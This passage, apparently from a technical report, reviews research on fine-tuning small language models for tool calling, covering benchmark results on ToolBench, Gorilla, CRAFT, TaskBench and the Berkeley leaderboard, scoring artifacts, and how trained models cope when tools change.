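Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate by 21 points with the workflow held constant. The workflow gave no comparable advantage to Maverick, which did three times as well when it could search repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the Qwen models in any other workflow, so it is unknown how much the workflow contributed to those models' scores.

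The comparison may also favour the trained models. Maverick's prompt included worked examples in the other workflows but not in plan-and-select, so the 10.1% may be too low. The correct answers in the test came from the same filtering process as the training data, so the Qwen models were trained on thousands of examples of which tools the filtering treats as necessary. This matters because an answer with even one extra tool fails the test.

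#### Tools the models had not seen

Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other collections without further training. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with Maverick in its best workflow.

| Collection | Qwen3, untrained | Qwen3, trained | Maverick, best workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G2 (about 9% of tools shared with training) | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
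| Gorilla (machine-learning models) | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT (maths, tables and images) | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench (daily tasks, media and machine learning) | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Training raised scores by 15 to 22 points on every collection, so the model had learned more than the names of its training tools. The gains on Gorilla, CRAFT and TaskBench are especially convincing because those tests used their original answers, without the filter. Maverick won on TaskBench by eight of 103 requests, which could be due to chance. Even after training, Qwen3 chose the wrong set of tools for about three-quarters of the ToolBench G2 requests, so it would still need checks in a live agent.

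### The fine-tuned model with a 77.55% pass rate

In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a much smaller model, Meta's OPT-350M (2022), which has 350 million parameters. On ToolBench, it passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests. The next best model, ToolLLaMA with 7 billion parameters, passed 30.18%, and ChatGPT passed 26.00%.

This is weak evidence that such a small model can run tools reliably. ChatGPT judged whether each written solution dealt with the request, and the tools didn't have to run, so a plausible solution could pass even if its calls would have failed. The pass rate also can't be compared with Zhou and colleagues' success rate, which requires an exact set of tools.

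Jhandi and colleagues trained OPT-350M on 187,542 ToolBench examples and tested it on similar ToolBench requests in the same format. It passed 79% of the requests in a category meant to contain unseen tools, but these also came from ToolBench. The researchers acknowledge that the model may not work as well with other collections of tools.

The comparison models date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that OPT-350M can beat a current large model. Jhandi and colleagues credit specialised training for its lead, but ToolLLaMA's developers also trained it on ToolBench. The researchers report no score for OPT-350M before training or for a newer model trained on the same examples, so how much the training helped is unknown.

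### Small models on edge devices

Edge devices, such as phones, need small models because they run them locally. In *TinyLLM*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of up to 4 billion parameters on the Berkeley leaderboard. The xLAM-2 models were specially trained to call tools. The table shows percentage accuracy by type of task. It uses the paper's detailed results because the paper's summary assigns some scores to the wrong models.

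| Model | One function offered | Choose a function | Several calls to one function | Calls to several functions | No suitable function | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 77.0 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 87.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 73.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 65.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 1.4 |
| xLAM-2, 3B | 75.3 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 78.5 | 68.3 | 55.6 |
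| xLAM-2, 1B | 63.2 | 83.0 | 73.0 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 35.3 |
| TinyAgent, 1.1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The xLAM-2 models did far better than the Qwen models in multi-turn conversations, but worse when no function was suitable. Their special training may explain both differences, although they also used native calls, while the Qwen models received their tools through the prompt.

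The perfect scores for TinyAgent and TinyLlama are misleading. When no function is suitable, the leaderboard counts any reply without a readable call as a correct decision not to call, so a model that never writes a readable call scores 100%.

Haque and colleagues conclude that these two models are too small, but Qwen3 did much better with only 0.6 billion parameters. TinyAgent's developers had trained it to write multi-step call plans in its own format, so the parser may have been unable to read those plans. The researchers also trained a model on pairs of better and worse replies but haven't published its leaderboard scores.

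### Problems outside the model

Training can sometimes get around an unsuitable parser by teaching the model a format the parser accepts, as it did for Phi-4-mini. This is usually harder than using a matching template and parser, which recovered almost all of Qwen2.5-Coder's calls without training.

Training can't get around a token mask, as Li and colleagues found with their four trained versions of a model. It also can't guarantee that a model will make a required call, so a gate is still useful after training.

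### When the tools change

Computing time may not be the main burden of training, because the developer must also collect correct examples, check them for problems such as stock refusals, and test the trained model again. Each of Kovalenko and Redchych's fine-tuning runs took about 10 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Reinforcement learning usually takes more computing time. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used about 1,800 hours on newer H200 processors for 48 training set-ups, or about 38 hours each.

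Changing the tools can make a trained model perform worse than an untrained one. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks with 13 tools that had only brief descriptions. The model handled new tool names, but when the researchers also merged the tools into five, its success rate fell to 2.7%, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model with the same merged tools.

Training with a better harness reduced this damage. With a different reinforcement learning method, a model trained with brief tool descriptions lost 47.8 points after the merger. One trained with detailed descriptions and a list of currently valid tools lost 17.3 points, falling from 86.9% to 69.6%. In a separate test with the original tools, adding this information only after training helped much less than including it from the start. A developer who plans to do both should therefore improve the harness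 before training the model.

Varied training examples can also help. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a tool that kept its familiar name but had a new description forbidding its use. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B lost about 50 points of accuracy. It lost only 4 points when 30% of its training examples included altered names, unexpected results or unrecoverable errors. Models trained with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning handled small format changes well, such as a new label for the arguments.

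With a redesigned harness, a developer can often handle a changed tool by editing its schema and the code that calls it. If only the names have changed, a mapper can keep showing the model the old ones and translate its calls. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) goes further and renames tools to suit what the model learned in its original training. A redesigned harness also needs maintenance, because a changed tool can break a gate or a mapper, but the developer can test those separately.

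Training is most worthwhile for skills that stay useful when the tools change, such as writing the native call format or dividing a request into steps. If the tools change every month, their names, arguments and approval rules belong in the harness, where you can update them without another training run.
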